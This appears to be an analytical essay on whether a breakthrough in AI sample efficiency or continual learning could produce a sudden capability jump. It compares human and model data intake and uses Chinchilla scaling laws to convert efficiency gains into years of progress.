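# A breakthrough in sample efficiency as a source of sudden jumps in AI capability

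## The forecast and its five links

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Present-day AI models have little of it. A language model processes far more text than a person could read in a lifetime before it writes competently, and it needs many more examples than a student does to learn a new skill. Some forecasters think that fixing this weakness could cause sudden progress. AI developers already run very large numbers of chips and hold records of what their models did for the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, puts the number of users at almost a billion. According to the forecast, an algorithm that learned from much less data would suddenly produce much more capable systems from the same chips and records.

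### How a model learns, and what learning costs

A large language model is a neural network, which consists of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a large collection of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of predictions. A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than a word. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers plan these runs with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size and the amount of its training data.

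A second stage refines the result. The developer may train the model on selected examples of good work, or use distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another model or group of models. The developer may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. A person or a program scores the rollouts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

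Compute is the amount of calculation training takes, measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. A learner is more compute-efficient if it needs less calculation to reach a given level of skill, and this can change separately from sample efficiency. For example, a developer might train a model on ten trillion tokens, processing each once, and then find a new method that reaches the same skill with one trillion tokens but processes each thirty times. Sample efficiency has risen tenfold, but compute efficiency has fallen to a third of what it was because the model now processes thirty trillion tokens in total instead of ten trillion. The new method would help a developer short of text but not one short of chips.

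Forecasters combine hardware and algorithms into effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A run of 10^26 FLOP with a method that needs a tenth as much computation as before counts as 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives an older example. In 2010 a council of scientific advisers to the US president reported that computers solved a benchmark production-planning problem about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for roughly 43,000.

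### Overhangs and discontinuities

An overhang here is a stock of resources, such as chips, data or records of use, that a new method could exploit at once. Writers use the word loosely. On LessWrong, a computing overhang is a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term for a situation in which, by the time developers have the software for powerful AI, enough hardware already exists to run many copies of it. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* recommends that, if people must keep the term, they use it for how quickly developers could scale up the largest training runs.

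Overhangs matter to the forecast because they could produce a discontinuity, a sudden jump measured by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives computer chess as an example. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.) The ratings of chess programs rose fairly steadily until 2007, when a single advance brought a bit over five years' worth of improvement. That is small on the scale in the group's *Discontinuous progress investigation*, where even a "moderate" discontinuity starts at ten years.

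By this measure, a large gain isn't necessarily sudden. If the 43,000-fold gain in production planning came evenly over those fifteen years, it amounted to about one doubling a year. In that case, anyone extrapolating the trend would have expected each doubling, so there was no discontinuity.

### Two ways of learning after release

Once a developer releases a model, its weights normally stay fixed. A user who praises an answer doesn't change them, as the news site Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. The model can still adapt within a session through in-context learning, which means picking up a task from material in the prompt without changing its weights. According to the forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a limit of 128,000 tokens is equivalent to a 300-page book, and models can learn new patterns from a handful of examples in the prompt, often about as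 efficiently as people do. The model loses what it learned this way when the session ends. The essay compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories and can follow a conversation but cannot form new memories.

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after release, carried from one session to the next. The research literature emphasizes making the improvement last. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the problem as acquiring new knowledge from a sequence of tasks while preserving earlier capabilities. It identifies the central difficulty as a trade-off, in which weights that change more easily learn more new material but lose more of the old. Researchers use the term catastrophic forgetting for cases where training on a new task wipes out skill at earlier ones.

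Developers work around the problem with software that stores instruction files or summaries of past conversations and loads them into the prompt at the start of the next session.

### The forecast as its proponents state it

The clearest statement of the forecast comes from Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. In a June 2025 essay, he described trying to use language models to edit transcripts and draft text (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). A model's suggestions improved after he rewrote a paragraph or so and told it what was wrong, but the improvement was gone by the next session. He thought this was the main reason large companies had not handed more of their work to AI. Solving the problem, he wrote, would bring "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models".

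His reason is that AI systems exist in many copies. A human employee learns one job at a time and cannot transfer that learning directly into a colleague's head. Copies of a model could work in thousands of jobs across the economy and pool what they learned, so that a single model would learn every job at once through them. Patel thought such a system might become a superintelligence quite quickly, even with no further progress in algorithms. In a shorter version posted on Twitter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he calls the result a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". In a software intelligence explosion, by contrast, AI systems improve AI software on a roughly fixed stock of chips, which accelerates further progress. Patel's version does not need any of the copies to do AI research, because the acceleration comes from copies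 in jobs such as accounting, editing and programming continually gaining experience and sharing it.

In the same essay, Patel gave 2032 as his 50/50 date for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar work. He expected a broken early version to come first, because AI companies have reason to release every innovation quickly. He was therefore not forecasting a surprise announcement, and citing him for an overnight jump overstates his claim.

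A more general argument, familiar from forum debates, leaves out experience on the job. Developers spend years scaling up an inefficient method, usually taken to be the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Then somebody finds a much better method before anyone has found one that is only somewhat better. The chips bought for the old method now provide many times more effective compute, which is why this is called an effective compute overhang. Developers can use the overhang as fast as they can rerun their training, so they quickly gain the equivalent of a hundredfold scale-up that would otherwise have taken years of building. In one variant, developers search for a better method because they have run out of good training text and keep adding chips without enough data to use them well. They then discover how to learn well without more text. A commenter under *Taboo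 “compute overhang”* described the core idea as the possibility that researchers are one or a few easily found insights away from building AGI on a much smaller compute budget than the largest training runs of the day.

The argument depends most on the condition that no intermediate method comes first. If one does, developers adopt it and use up some of the overhang before the best method arrives.

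### Learning from fewer examples, and keeping what one learns

Patel's phrase "continual learning" covers two abilities that need separate treatment, learning from very few examples and keeping what is learned. *CLaaS* (2026), a paper on training models from the feedback they get in use, separates them. It places forgetting under continual learning and defines online learning as the ability to learn from a stream of observations that each come once. Patel discussed the data question separately in a later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he gives sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence.

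A new employee normally has both abilities, so it is easy to overlook that they are separate. For example, a new clerk in a building firm's accounts office might book three invoices to the wrong project. When her supervisor corrects them on her second day, she would see the rule. In her fourth week she would still follow it, and she would not have forgotten the bookkeeping she knew when she arrived.

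An AI system in the clerk's place that learned from few examples but kept nothing overnight would also see the rule after three corrections. It would need them again each morning, so over twenty working days the supervisor would make the same three corrections twenty times. The office could save the rule in a file that the system reads each morning, which works well for a rule that fits in a sentence. It works less well for what the clerk picks up without anyone putting it into words, such as which suppliers' mistakes are worth a phone call.

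A system with the opposite profile keeps everything but learns slowly. Suppose it needs two thousand corrected invoices to learn the rule and handles fifty a day. After a month it has seen a thousand and still gets the project codes wrong. But if the developer has placed copies in a hundred similar offices and can merge what they retain, the copies together see five thousand invoices a day, and every copy knows the rule by the first evening. Retention and pooling then make up for poor sample efficiency, but only for rules that the offices share. Evidence about one supervisor's private preferences comes only from that supervisor's office, so copies elsewhere don't help the system learn them.

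Much better sample efficiency without retention would reduce the data needed for training and help wherever examples are scarce, but each released model would stay as its developer left it. If models could retain what they learned but were no more sample-efficient, the developers with the most users would benefit most, in the tasks that users perform most often.

### The five links

Stated in full, the forecast of a jump makes five claims.

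1. A large gap exists. People, or some other learner, reach a given skill from far less data than AI models need, and the difference reflects how they learn and not merely how one counts the data.

2. An algorithm can close much of that gap. It has to run on digital chips, researchers have to be able to find it, and it has to work in models as large as the leading ones.

3. The algorithm arrives abruptly. Most of the gain comes in one step, or in a few steps within months, and no long series of partial improvements uses it up beforehand. In replying to Patel's essay Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the intuition behind this claim. The lack of continual learning struck him as the kind of limit that holds until somebody finds a "magic trick", as *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* records. His precedent was the use of reinforcement learning to improve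 the step-by-step reasoning that models write out before they answer.

4. Existing compute converts into capability. Either the new method needs less calculation as well as less data, or developers have chips to spare and lack only the data to use them on. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the difficulty in a comment under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay: if sample-efficient learning turns out to be very expensive in compute, the rapid rise that Patel describes might not be so rapid.

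5. Existing deployment experience converts too. Deployment experience is the record of what models did in real use and how it turned out. The second half of that definition is the demanding one, because a conversation that a user simply closes leaves a record of what the model did and hardly any of whether it helped. Developers also need permission to train on the records, and a model that can absorb them without forgetting its other skills.

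These claims can fail separately, with different consequences. If the gap is real but researchers close it in ten steps over fifteen years, the world ends up with the same algorithm but sees no jump. If the advance comes all at once but requires a lot of compute, the jump might be confined to fields where data is scarce and chips are plentiful, with robotics an obvious candidate. Even if the advance is abrupt and needs little compute, the records of use could contain too little information about outcomes to be of much value. Developers would then gain a great deal from retraining on text and recorded demonstrations, but they would not get anything like Patel's pooled workforce.

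The two versions of the forecast also depend on different things. The forum argument requires existing chips that can be converted, but it doesn't require deployment experience. Patel's argument depends most on experience, much of which the copies would gain only after the advance, as they worked. The old records would give those copies a head start, but its size depends on what developers have kept.

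## How much less data people need

Forecasters compare AI models with people because people show that much more efficient learning is possible. An algorithm might one day learn from even less data than a person does, but nobody has evidence of that. So if people need a thousandth of the data that a language model needs to reach the same skill, the comparison can justify forecasting a jump in efficiency of about a thousandfold at most.

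### Two hundred million tokens

In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay on data, Patel estimated that a person takes in about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, assuming they hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. The arithmetic is roughly right, since sixteen waking hours a day for eighteen years is about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words. He put the training data of the most capable models of the day at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and called the difference "close to a million fold".

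A training set of 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, and one of 100 trillion is 500,000 times. The ratio reaches a million only at 200 trillion tokens. Developers have disclosed smaller training sets. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post arguing that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Those give ratios between 74,000 and 200,000.

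Recordings of families suggest that Patel's figure of 2,000 words an hour is slightly high for small children. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, pooled hand-made transcripts of 42 children's days and found an average of 1,537 words of adult speech an hour. At twelve hours a day, that is 561,000 words a month. *Dutch Author Recognition Test* reports that Gilkerson and colleagues recorded over 300 families with children under three and found about 12,500 words a day, with estimates ranging from under 5,000 to over 20,000.

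Many other published figures reuse Gilkerson's recordings, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) rounds the daily number to 13,000 words, which gives 19 million in the first four years. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives 2 to 7 million words a year and under 100 million by age 13. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) lists three estimates for the first five years: 15 to 55 million, 10 to 35 million and 6 to 60 million words.

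In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) used a study whose participants wore microphones and spoke about 16,000 words a day. Assuming that people hear as many words as they speak, they get through 11.7 million a year and 234 million by age 20. That is close to Patel's number, but half of it is the person's own speech. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, Frank (2023) estimated bounds for a 20-year-old of about 30 million words for someone who has heard very little language and about 400 million for someone who has heard a lot and also reads two or three books a week. The table compares these people with training sets of two sizes, counting a word as one token.

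| Person | Words by about age 20 | Ratio to 10 trillion tokens | Ratio to 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little language, Frank | 30 million | 330,000 | 3,300,000 |
| Average person, Dwarkesh Podcast | 200 million | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Conversation only, Brysbaert and colleagues | 234 million | 43,000 | 430,000 |
| Much talk and many books, Frank | 400 million | 25,000 | 250,000 |
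| Imaginary reader, 16 hours a day, Brysbaert and colleagues | 2.1 billion | 4,800 | 48,000 |

Even someone who did nothing but read from birth would have seen thousands of times less text than a model. Frank points out that a child who hears far less language than most can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

### Driving and robot arms

Patel also compares people and AI on single skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that, even counting the sixteen years of physical experience before that, the teenager needs a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving cars.

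A rough check supports his claim for Tesla but not for Waymo. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* reports that Waymo has driven about 200 million autonomous miles on public roads, and that Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles using its supervised self-driving software. At 30 miles an hour, that is nearly 7 million hours for Waymo and about 330 million for Tesla. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so Waymo's total is about 70 times as long and Tesla's about 3,600 times. Mileage is a poor measure of how much data the software needs, though, because the cars may have driven more miles than it had to learn from, and because these totals leave out the billions of miles that Waymo simulates.

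In the comments under that post, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, agreed that comparing thirty hours of lessons with Waymo's mileage ignores the teenager's earlier life. But he argued that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of eighteen years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in thirty hours. If anyone could, he said, somebody would have done it, because it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The post's author answered that the resulting model might not fit in a car's computer. He gave 60% odds that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, but nobody has run that experiment.

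Patel's other example is that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while AI systems still can't do complex, open-ended tasks after training on millions of hours of demonstrations. He gives no measurements for this comparison, and the operator already has a lifetime of experience using their hands.

### What evolution could have supplied

Some people regard evolution as the human equivalent of pretraining, which would make it unfair to count only what a person sees after birth. Patel replies that the human genome is too small to hold anything like a trained network. He puts it at about 3 GB, of which only 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes. His figure allows a whole byte for each of about 3 billion base pairs, but a base pair has four possible values and needs only two bits. The genome therefore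 fits into about 750 MB, which strengthens his argument.

The genome does have room for a good starting design. Patel thinks evolution found the brain's training settings and its loss functions, the formulas that define what counts as a mistake. Frank mentions theories in which infants start with some grasp of objects, agents and events. If either is right, evolution explains why people learn efficiently, but they still learn efficiently. The forecast is that researchers will find a compact design like this that makes learning faster.

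Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on prior knowledge in a new task. Their experiment, which *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes, used a simple platform game that people normally finished in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the objects so that players couldn't recognize a ladder or a monster by sight, people took over twenty minutes and explored almost at random. A reinforcement learning agent playing a smaller related game barely slowed down when the researchers removed most of the same cues, because it had never used them. Prior knowledge therefore accounts for at least a factor of ten in the gap between a person and an untrained network on a new game. The experiment can't separate what evolution supplied from what the players learned as children, which came from their 200 million tokens and whatever they saw and touched.

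Patel also argues that, whatever pretraining makes up for, a pretrained model should learn its next skill from as little data as an educated adult needs. Instead, by his account, developers employ at least hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rubrics, even for turning old documents into tidy Word files. A student might practise a textbook problem once or twice, while a common reinforcement learning method has the model attempt each task hundreds to thousands of times. This is good evidence of waste, but it shows how much data developers use, and the minimum could be much lower. Developers have had little reason to economize on examples, because a model's skills earn back their training cost over billions of sessions.

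### What the senses add

A count of words leaves out nearly everything a child sees, hears and touches. In 2024 the AI researcher Yann LeCun calculated that a four-year-old has received about 1,150 terabytes of visual data, 57 times as much as a text collection of 20 terabytes. He assumed that two million optic nerve fibres each carry ten bytes a second for 16,000 waking hours. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects several of his inputs. Measurements in guinea pigs suggest that a fibre carries about ten bits a second, not ten bytes. The two eyes see mostly the same scene, and text collections have grown. With these corrections, a twelve-year-old's eyes have delivered about 300 terabytes, around fifteen times the information in a collection of 40 trillion tokens.

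Patel estimates that a person takes in only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens of sensory input by adulthood. At the post's own rate of four bits of information per token, 300 terabytes would equal 600 trillion tokens, over a thousand times Patel's estimate. Much of the disagreement must come from how to discount repetition, because most of what a child sees in one second is the same as what she saw in the second before.

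Both Patel and Byrnes think blind and deaf people show that most of this data doesn't matter. Byrnes says from memory that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as everyone else except at tasks that need the missing sense. Patel adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and still have fully general intelligence.

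This rules out the sheer volume of vision as the explanation, but not experience of the physical world. If vision is 99% of the total, a blind twelve-year-old has still received about 3 terabytes through the other senses, roughly a seventh of the information in the 40-trillion-token collection. By that count the gap is sevenfold rather than 200,000-fold, and a measure that varies this much is a poor guide. A blind child also handles objects, asks questions and finds out what happens, and neither total accounts for the value of choosing one's own experiences.

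### Breadth, and learning from the prompt

A frontier model learns law, medicine, dozens of programming languages and the plots of obscure novels. No person learns all of that, so some of the model's training data must go toward breadth. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on two models of different sizes, hints that breadth is separable from reasoning ability. The smaller model did much worse on tests of world knowledge, which the report attributes to its having fewer weights to store facts in. At its highest reasoning setting, though, it beat the previous best openly available model at code and mathematical reasoning. This comparison concerns model size, not training set size, so it supports the breadth argument only indirectly.

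The breadth of what models learn can't explain how much data they need for a narrow skill such as formatting Word files. Defenders of current models would answer that, for narrow skills, human learning should be compared with in-context learning. On this view, pretraining corresponds to childhood, and a trained model, which can often pick up a new notation from one example, learns about as fast as a trained adult. A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's essay added that people would be much worse than language models at predicting the next token, so it is unfair to compare how much data each needs to reach the same prediction error. The reader also thought models might learn a new language from material in the prompt with far less data than people need.

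These are fair points about trained models, but models need a lot of data to acquire the ability to learn from a prompt. Frank observed in 2023 that language models trained on about as much text as a person encounters showed no in-context learning, and in his 2026 paper he still found that it typically emerges only with vastly more data than children receive. A child acquires both the general ability and particular skills from the same small amount of data.

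### Giving both learners the same data

Training models on what children hear is the cleanest way to separate inefficiency from differences in how data is counted. For grammar, this greatly shrinks the gap between models and people. Warstadt and colleagues ran a competition to train models on at most 100 million words, and the winning entries beat models trained on trillions of words on the competition's own tests. The additional data had evidently done little to improve the larger models' grammar.

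Language models trained on smaller amounts of data generalize differently from children. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a child moves the helper verb that belongs to the main verb and gets "Can the dog that is barking swim?" A learner that follows word order moves the first helper verb and gets "Is the dog that barking can swim?" In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), models trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children preferred the second kind of question, an error children very rarely make.

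In a 2026 study, Frank fitted a model to the vocabulary growth of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as age raised to a power, κ. If κ is 1, every word heard counts the same, so a child who is 10% older and has heard 10% more words has 10% better odds. His estimates for the children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 12, being 10% older roughly triples the odds. He then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, about what a three-year-old has heard, and their κ stayed near 1.

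Children's learning may accelerate partly because their brains mature, which no algorithm would copy directly. Frank suggests that it also accelerates because children use the language they know to work out the rest. His vocabulary data come from parents' reports, and he inferred the result from which formula fit best rather than from an experiment. The transcripts also omit what the child was looking at. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on individual children's input, concludes that the make-up and coverage of that input matter as well as its quantity.

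### How much of the gap is real

Of the adjustments above, only the one for breadth can be put into numbers. Suppose a model knows as much as a thousand people who have never heard or read the same thing. Together they would have taken in 200 billion tokens, and training sets of 10 to 100 trillion tokens would be 50 to 500 times larger. Real people's input overlaps heavily, so a thousand is a high estimate. With a hundred people, the training sets would be 500 to 5,000 times larger. Nobody has measured which number of people is right, and counting what people take in through their senses would lower the result by an unknown amount.

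A real inefficiency of between fifty and a few thousand times is therefore easier to defend than one of a million. Patel himself summarizes the gap as thousands to millions of times, which is mostly above that range, and calculates that making models larger would not close a gap of thousands. The post that tries to explain away the gap still accepts that models might stay a hundred times less efficient than people indefinitely. The inefficiency is probably smallest in grammar, where models can learn a lot from 100 million words, and largest in physical skills such as handling objects, where robots have neither a child's years of practice nor a collection of text to make up for it.

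## What a gain in sample efficiency would be worth

If people need fifty to a few thousand times less data than language models do, an algorithm as sample-efficient as people would be a large improvement. How much it would help a developer depends on what the developer is short of. We can roughly estimate the value of a gain in sample efficiency by using scaling laws to convert it into an equivalent amount of compute, then using the yearly growth of compute to convert that into years of progress.

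### The Chinchilla law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with up to about 16 billion weights on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the prediction error that training reduces. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of training tokens, each used once.

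E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the error from having a limited number of weights, and B/D^β is the error from having seen a limited amount of text. A and B scale these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. With β at 0.28, ten times as much text cuts the data term by nearly half. The two terms together make up the reducible error, the part a developer can lower.

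Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about C = 6ND FLOP. For each token, making the prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Two sets of constants are in common use. The second comes from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The paper refitted the formula to 240 data points read off a published chart.

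| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The refit is better because the original fitting program stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The refit also implies that a developer should train on about 20 tokens per weight, which matches Chinchilla, the 70-billion-weight model that gave the law its name and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The original constants imply about 70. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the 20-token rule holds under three ways of counting the original models' weights, whose results differ by up to 15.2%.

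With a fixed compute budget, a developer can have a larger model or more training tokens, but not both. At the best balance, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged. That happens when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β, which rearranges to

A/N^α = (β/α) · B/D^β

With the original constants, the size term is then 45% of the reducible error and the data term is 55%.

### Why larger models can't close the gap

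Larger models need less data to reach the same loss, but Patel calculates in his Dwarkesh Podcast essay that, with the Chinchilla constants, even infinitely many weights would cut the data needed only about tenfold. He is responding to the idea that models could match human sample efficiency by growing closer to the size of the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, and he puts the largest current models at roughly 5 trillion weights. If a synapse is worth about one weight, the idea goes, perhaps making models ten or a hundred times larger would be enough.

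The balance condition gives his result. Suppose a developer starts at the best balance and lets the number of weights grow without limit. The size term vanishes. To keep the same loss, the data term can now grow until it equals the old reducible error, which was (1 + β/α) times the old data term. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^β, the developer can cut the data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

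That is about 8.5 with the original constants and about 7 with the refit. A finite increase in model size saves less data. A model twenty times larger, which is about Patel's figure for the brain, would need 4.5 times less data, and one a hundred times larger would need 6 times less.

The formula adds the two terms as if model size and data didn't affect each other. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption at Meta on two large sets of training runs. They found that the additive law is accurate in the middle of the range, but its errors reach several percent when the model is very large or very small for its data. Patel's thought experiment is an extreme case of a large model on little data. They got a better fit by raising the sum to a power k, which was between 0.31 and 0.45 on those runs.

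Closing the gap with size still looks implausible under the new law. Two models have the same loss exactly when the sums inside the bracket are equal, so the balance condition and the cap keep the same form, and only the fitted exponents differ. Across the fits that Videau and colleagues report, old form and new, the cap runs from about 2.6 to 14. Schaeffer and colleagues distorted the weight counts to see what would break. Adding or subtracting a constant moved α between 0.2 and 0.48, which with the refit's β would put the cap at about 17 and a little under 5, respectively. Only their most extreme distortion, which counted a model ten times larger as over a thousand times larger, takes the cap past fifty, the low end of the gap, and then only to about 55.

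### A gain at no extra cost

Suppose a new algorithm learns as much from one token as the old one learned from m tokens, using the same compute per token. Training on D tokens still takes 6ND operations, but mD replaces D in the data term. The old algorithm would need 6NmD operations to get the same result, so an m-fold gain in sample efficiency is worth exactly m times the compute.

This also holds for Videau and colleagues' law, and for any other formula in N and D, because it relies only on training compute being proportional to weights times tokens. It is why a better learner would create a compute overhang. A thousandfold gain of this kind would let each existing chip do as much training as a thousand chips do now.

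At the best balance, reducible error falls in proportion to m^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the original constants, the exponent is about −0.15, so a tenfold gain cuts reducible error by about 30% and a thousandfold gain cuts it by about 65%. With the refit constants, the same gains cut it by 34% and 71%.

To get the whole benefit with the original constants and m = 1,000, the developer has to train a model 23 times larger on a twenty-third as many real tokens. Such a model would need about 23 times as much compute to write each token. That would be a problem for Patel's version of the forecast, in which copies of one model work in thousands of jobs at once, because the same chips could run only a twenty-third as many copies.

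A developer who kept the old model size would avoid the extra compute needed to run a larger model but lose a good part of the gain. The data term would almost disappear while the size term stayed the same, so reducible error would fall by 47%. Achieving the same reduction through ordinary scaling would take about 62 times as much compute. The number of chips available for running models, as well as for training them, therefore limits how much of a thousandfold gain is usable at once.

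The developer could also use the gain to reduce training compute. A model that used to take 10^26 FLOP to train would take 10^23, and many organisations that cannot afford the largest runs could then train it.

### A gain bought with extra calculation

Many methods learn more from each token by using more computation on it. If a method learns m times as much from each token but uses c times the computation, then by the same reasoning the gain in effective compute is m/c. When c equals m, the developer needs less data but the same amount of computation, so existing chips can do no more than before.

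Making models larger is another way to gain sample efficiency by using more compute. The model that is twenty times larger needs 4.5 times less data to reach the same loss, but each token takes twenty times as much compute, so training takes about 4.4 times as much compute in total.

In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues tried to train the best model they could on a fixed 200 million tokens, with no limit on compute. Their best single model was about twice as sample-efficient as a well-tuned standard recipe, but judging by its size and number of passes through the data, it took about 4.7 times as much compute. A developer with access to more text would do better to collect twice as much and use the standard recipe. The work is meant for a future in which text is the scarce resource. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the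 compute developers use for pretraining grows fourfold.

Once good text runs out, a method that learns more from each token has some value even if it needs proportionally more calculation, and the formula shows how much. Suppose a developer has used all the good text and then acquires a hundred times as many chips. Using them all to train a larger model cuts reducible error by 36%, which is what 18 times the chips would achieve with unlimited text. If a new method learns 12.5 times as much from each token, using 12.5 times the calculation, the developer can restore the balance between model size and data. The cut in reducible error then grows to 51%, the same as a hundredfold increase in chips would achieve with unlimited text. The method makes the added chips about 5.6 times as effective for this developer, even though it saves no calculation.

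A gain in sample efficiency that comes from using more compute can therefore make use of chips left idle by a shortage of text, but it can't make them worth more than they would have been with plenty of text. It also needs many idle chips to have a large effect. Developers already have other uses for spare compute, such as reinforcement learning, which Patel describes as a kind of synthetic data generation, and chips used that way aren't idle.

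So it matters a lot which sort of gain a forecaster has in mind. The comparison with humans doesn't show which sort to expect, since the number of words a child hears doesn't measure how much calculation the child's brain does on each one.

### The conversion to years

If a gain in sample efficiency adds no compute per sample, it can be expressed as years of growth in effective compute. Suppose developers increase the compute of their largest training runs fivefold each year, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, so an m-fold gain is worth log m / log 15 years. A tenfold gain is worth about 10 months, a thousandfold gain about two and a half years, and a millionfold gain about five years.

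Published estimates of the growth rates are a little lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) uses 4.1-fold a year for compute. For algorithms, it reports an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, and its own reconstruction of the same period gives 2.1-fold. The table shows how each choice changes the answer. The last row is an invented slowdown, for comparison.

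| Yearly growth in compute and algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 15 | 10 months | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 4.1 and 2.83 | 11.6 | 11 months | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| 4.1 and 2.1 | 8.6 | 13 months | 3.2 years | 6.4 years |
| 4.1 and no better algorithms | 4.1 | 20 months | 4.9 years | 9.8 years |
| 2 and 1.5 | 3 | 25 months | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |

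The answer changes little across the range of growth rates that people have estimated. In the first three rows, closing a fifty- to three-thousand-fold gap would be worth between about one and a half and four years of progress. If the advance came all at once, developers could make that much progress in the weeks or months it takes to rerun their training.

Whether that counts as a discontinuity depends partly on the definition. AI Impacts requires a jump worth ten years of progress for a "moderate" discontinuity. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that is a factor of nearly 600 billion, far more than any estimate of the human advantage. Progress is already so fast that even an enormous algorithmic gain would be worth only a few years of it. The same gain would be worth more years if progress had slowed beforehand, as the bottom row shows. A forecaster who expects chip supplies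 to run short should therefore expect a larger jump, measured in years, from the same discovery.

Chips and algorithms might also slow down together. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the algorithmic progress they could reconstruct to two changes that help more at larger scale, the switch to the transformer and the switch to Chinchilla's balance of model size and data. If they are right, some of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is a by-product of growing compute and would fade without that growth. They also show that the measured rate depends on the baseline. In a series of ever larger models that use mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to older LSTM networks, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers of the same size, because the advantage over those is a constant factor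 of two. Today's models are the natural baseline for a forecast of the next few years, so the right algorithmic rate may be lower than the historical one. That would favour the longer times in the table.

### A lower curve or a steeper one

All these conversions assume that the new method multiplies the value of data by the same m at every scale, which in the formula means a smaller B with the same β. A better algorithm might instead raise β, making the curve steeper and the gain larger as the amount of data grows.

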